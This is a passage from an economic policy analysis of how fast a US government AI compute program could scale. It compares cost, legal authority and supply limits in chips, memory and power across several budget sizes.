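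It would also be expensive, and the money would not add any chips. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, when it had about 1 million H100-equivalents on average, so it paid roughly $15,000 a year for each. Rents have risen about 30 percent since, so 6 million would cost about $120 billion a year. The price could be higher. Anthropic recently agreed to pay xAI up to $15 billion a year for its Colossus 1 data center, which has 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2. That is at most $50,000 for each H100-equivalent, and at that price 6 million would cost $300 billion a year. The government might also have to compensate the labs for lost sales, and Anthropic's revenue alone was reportedly approaching $45 billion a year by May 2026.

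The government has less legal power to seize private resources than Berg and Ho suggest. They write that the Defense Production Act lets it requisition resources for generating energy, but the act's requisition power lapsed in 1953. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. A takeover of AI data centers would therefore need either the owners' consent or a new law. Voluntary contracts are easier, as the Colossus deal shows.

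Paying for factories early is the slowest of the three but adds the most output. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner estimated in 2024 that a very large chip factory costs about $20 billion. A single year's $244 billion could in principle pay for a dozen, but none would open for several years.

Even a modest amount of extra capacity brings a large benefit. Suppose earlier payments had raised output by 10 percent at every price before the government placed its $244 billion order. With an elasticity of 0.1, prices would then rise 12 percent instead of 22 percent, and the government would take about $106 billion of goods from private buyers instead of $180 billion. Adding 10 percent more capacity helps as much as raising the elasticity from 0.1 to 1.

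The Defense Production Act's finance powers and subsidies like those of the CHIPS Act, a US law that supports domestic chipmaking, would allow such payments. But the government might not find a willing seller, since Samsung reportedly turned down a similar offer from Elon Musk. The government could, however, make promises that private customers can't, such as to buy the output for ten years whatever happens to AI. That would remove memory makers' fear of idle plants, as the pool orders of 1951 did for tool builders.

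| Route | When compute arrives | Cost | Legal means | New output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order new equipment | Months with priority; probably 2028 or later without | $244 billion for $150–220 billion worth of goods at old prices | Appropriation; priority orders | From about a tenth to half of what the government gets |
| Take over existing compute | Weeks to months | Roughly $120–300 billion a year for 6 million H100-equivalents | Contracts; a new law for compulsion | None |
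| Pay for factories early | Two to five years | About $20 billion for a very large chip factory | Loans, purchase commitments, subsidies | Most of it |

A government in a hurry would probably use all three, taking over compute for the first year while it waited for its spending on factories to increase supply. It would have to start paying for the factories immediately, because each month of delay would prolong the program's reliance on compute taken from other users.

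### Could industry keep up?

Aschenbrenner argues that American industry could meet an even larger demand. He projects that the largest training cluster will need about 10 GW in 2028 and 100 GW in 2030. The 2030 cluster would cost over $1 trillion and use more than 20 percent of US electricity production. He expects power to be the main constraint but thinks natural gas could supply it. A 100 GW cluster would need about 1,200 new gas wells, which 40 rigs could drill in less than a year. The gas plants would cost about $100 billion and take about two years to build. He thinks the real obstacles are permits, regulation and climate commitments, which the country could change.

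His spending forecast has held up well and was, if anything, too cautious. He expected world AI investment of about $500 billion in 2026, and it is closer to $1 trillion. His claim about supply has held up less well. He identified high-bandwidth memory (HBM) and advanced packaging as the main near-term limits, but called them "comparatively 'easy' to scale." HBM output has grown fast, but largely at the expense of ordinary memory, and changing regulations will not produce new cleanrooms in a year. He may still be right about 2030.

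The gas argument has a similar gap. He concedes that generators and turbines are harder than drilling. The two-year construction time also assumes that turbines are available, and even then a plant ordered in early 2027 would be finished after Berg and Ho's deadline.

Dean is more cautious about production. He expects the world's stock of AI compute to grow from 10 million H100-equivalents in early 2025 to 100 million by the end of 2027, or 2.25 times a year. Better chips contribute a factor of 1.35 a year and higher production a factor of 1.65. Packaging and high-bandwidth memory limit production, because makers could double their raw capacity each year but would lose some of the gain to more difficult designs. Ordinary wafer production doesn't limit AI chips until after 2027, because in 2023 AI used at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes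 most advanced chips. After 2027, he expects production growth to slow from 1.65 to about 1.25 times a year.

Comparing his forecast with events gives a rough test of how much the extra money has bought.

| | Dean's forecast | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock, end of 2025 | 18 million | About 20 million sold (Epoch AI) |
| AI spending in 2026 | $600 billion | Approaching $1 trillion a year (Epoch AI) |
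| World stock, end of 2026 | 40 million | About 60 million if it triples again |

Spending in 2026 has been about two-thirds higher than forecast. If the stock is near 40 million at the end of the year, most of the extra money will have gone into higher prices. If it is near 60 million, supply will have responded much better than the memory figures suggest, and the elasticity of 1 will deserve more weight. The actual and forecast spending figures may not cover the same items, so only a large difference in the stock would be informative.

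Epoch AI raises a different question, whether private money will keep flowing. OpenAI and Anthropic have grown partly by taking a larger share of the world's compute. If they start with 20 percent and grow a third faster than the total, they will have about 80 percent within five years. After that, they can grow only as fast as total production. For them to keep quadrupling their compute each year, the industry would then have to more than double its capital spending annually, which Epoch AI thinks is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth. The largest cloud companies already spend most of their operating profits on capital investment.

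Investors have begun to react. The four largest spenders lost about $900 billion of market value after reporting their third-quarter results, according to Business Standard's *AI capex boom* (2026). Google, Meta and Amazon had a combined free cash flow of minus $45.2 billion, down from plus $36.4 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarizes the *Financial Times*. Alphabet plans to raise $85 billion by selling securities, and Meta $95 billion. Spending plans have not fallen much yet. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, plans to invest $278 billion in 2027, up from $88 billion in 2026.

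If investors did pull back, a state program could replace their spending, because a government doesn't need a commercial return. Suppose private companies cut their spending by $244 billion in the same year that the government added that amount. Prices would stay the same, the government would get full value for its money, and factories that might have stood idle would keep running. The program would prevent a fall in total output rather than raise it.

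Supply from abroad is a harder problem. Dean credits TSMC with about 90 percent of its market and South Korea's SK Hynix with about 60 percent of HBM. Berg and Ho point out that a war over Taiwan might prompt a crash program and would also make it less likely that Nvidia could deliver the chips. The government's only quick route would then be to take over the compute already in the country. Aschenbrenner cares less about where the chips are made than about where the data centers are. Because building chip factories in the United States has been slow and costly, he would rather have new ones in Japan and South Korea, which would spread the risk but not remove it.

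Skilled people may also be scarce. In 2025 Meta offered top AI researchers enormous pay packages, according to Epoch AI, as one would expect when many employers compete for a small group. Goolsbee found that federal research money raised scientists' pay, which suggests that a government program would push AI researchers' pay higher. Pooling the labs would help somewhat, because several teams now do overlapping work, but many researchers might refuse to join a government project.

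Some work has to happen in sequence. Berg and Ho note that a developer has to do scaling experiments and smaller trial runs before a much larger training run, which may partly explain why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer and needed more human effort than expected. Their plan would increase training compute about 500-fold in two and a half years. An AI program could skip some trial runs, much as Apollo skipped stage-by-stage flight tests, but it would risk wasting a 100-day run that used most of the country's chips.

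### The limit at each size and date

The table assumes that the government spends the sum each year, that private companies spend $1 trillion a year, and that suppliers have no advance notice. The price column uses an elasticity of 0.1 and applies only to the first year. "Money" means that a larger budget would buy the program nearly proportionately more.

| Program, per year | First-year price rise | To the end of 2027 | To about 2029 | Into the 2030s |
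|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion (Genesis Mission) | 0.5% | Money | Money | Money |
| $46 billion (defense request) | 4% | Money, then sites with power | Money | Money |
| $122 billion (Manhattan share) | 11% | Supply: memory | Between the two | Money, if factories were paid for early |
| $244 billion (Apollo share) | 22% | Supply: memory, and power for a single site | Supply: power and packaging | Money, if factories were paid for early |
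| $1 trillion | 88% | Supply: nearly everything | Supply: memory, wafers and power | Supply: wafers and power |

The entries after 2027 are judgments based on lead times, and the boundaries between them are approximate. When supply can expand this little, even the smallest program takes most of its chips from other buyers. Other buyers don't notice a $5 billion program because it is only half a percent of the market.

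Politics could stop the larger programs before supply does. The $60 billion for defense in the House Republicans' reconciliation plan is a quarter of one year's spending on an Apollo-sized AI program. Congress would probably approve an Apollo-sized budget only after a shock. If that shock were a war over Taiwan, supply would be the limit in every row but the first.
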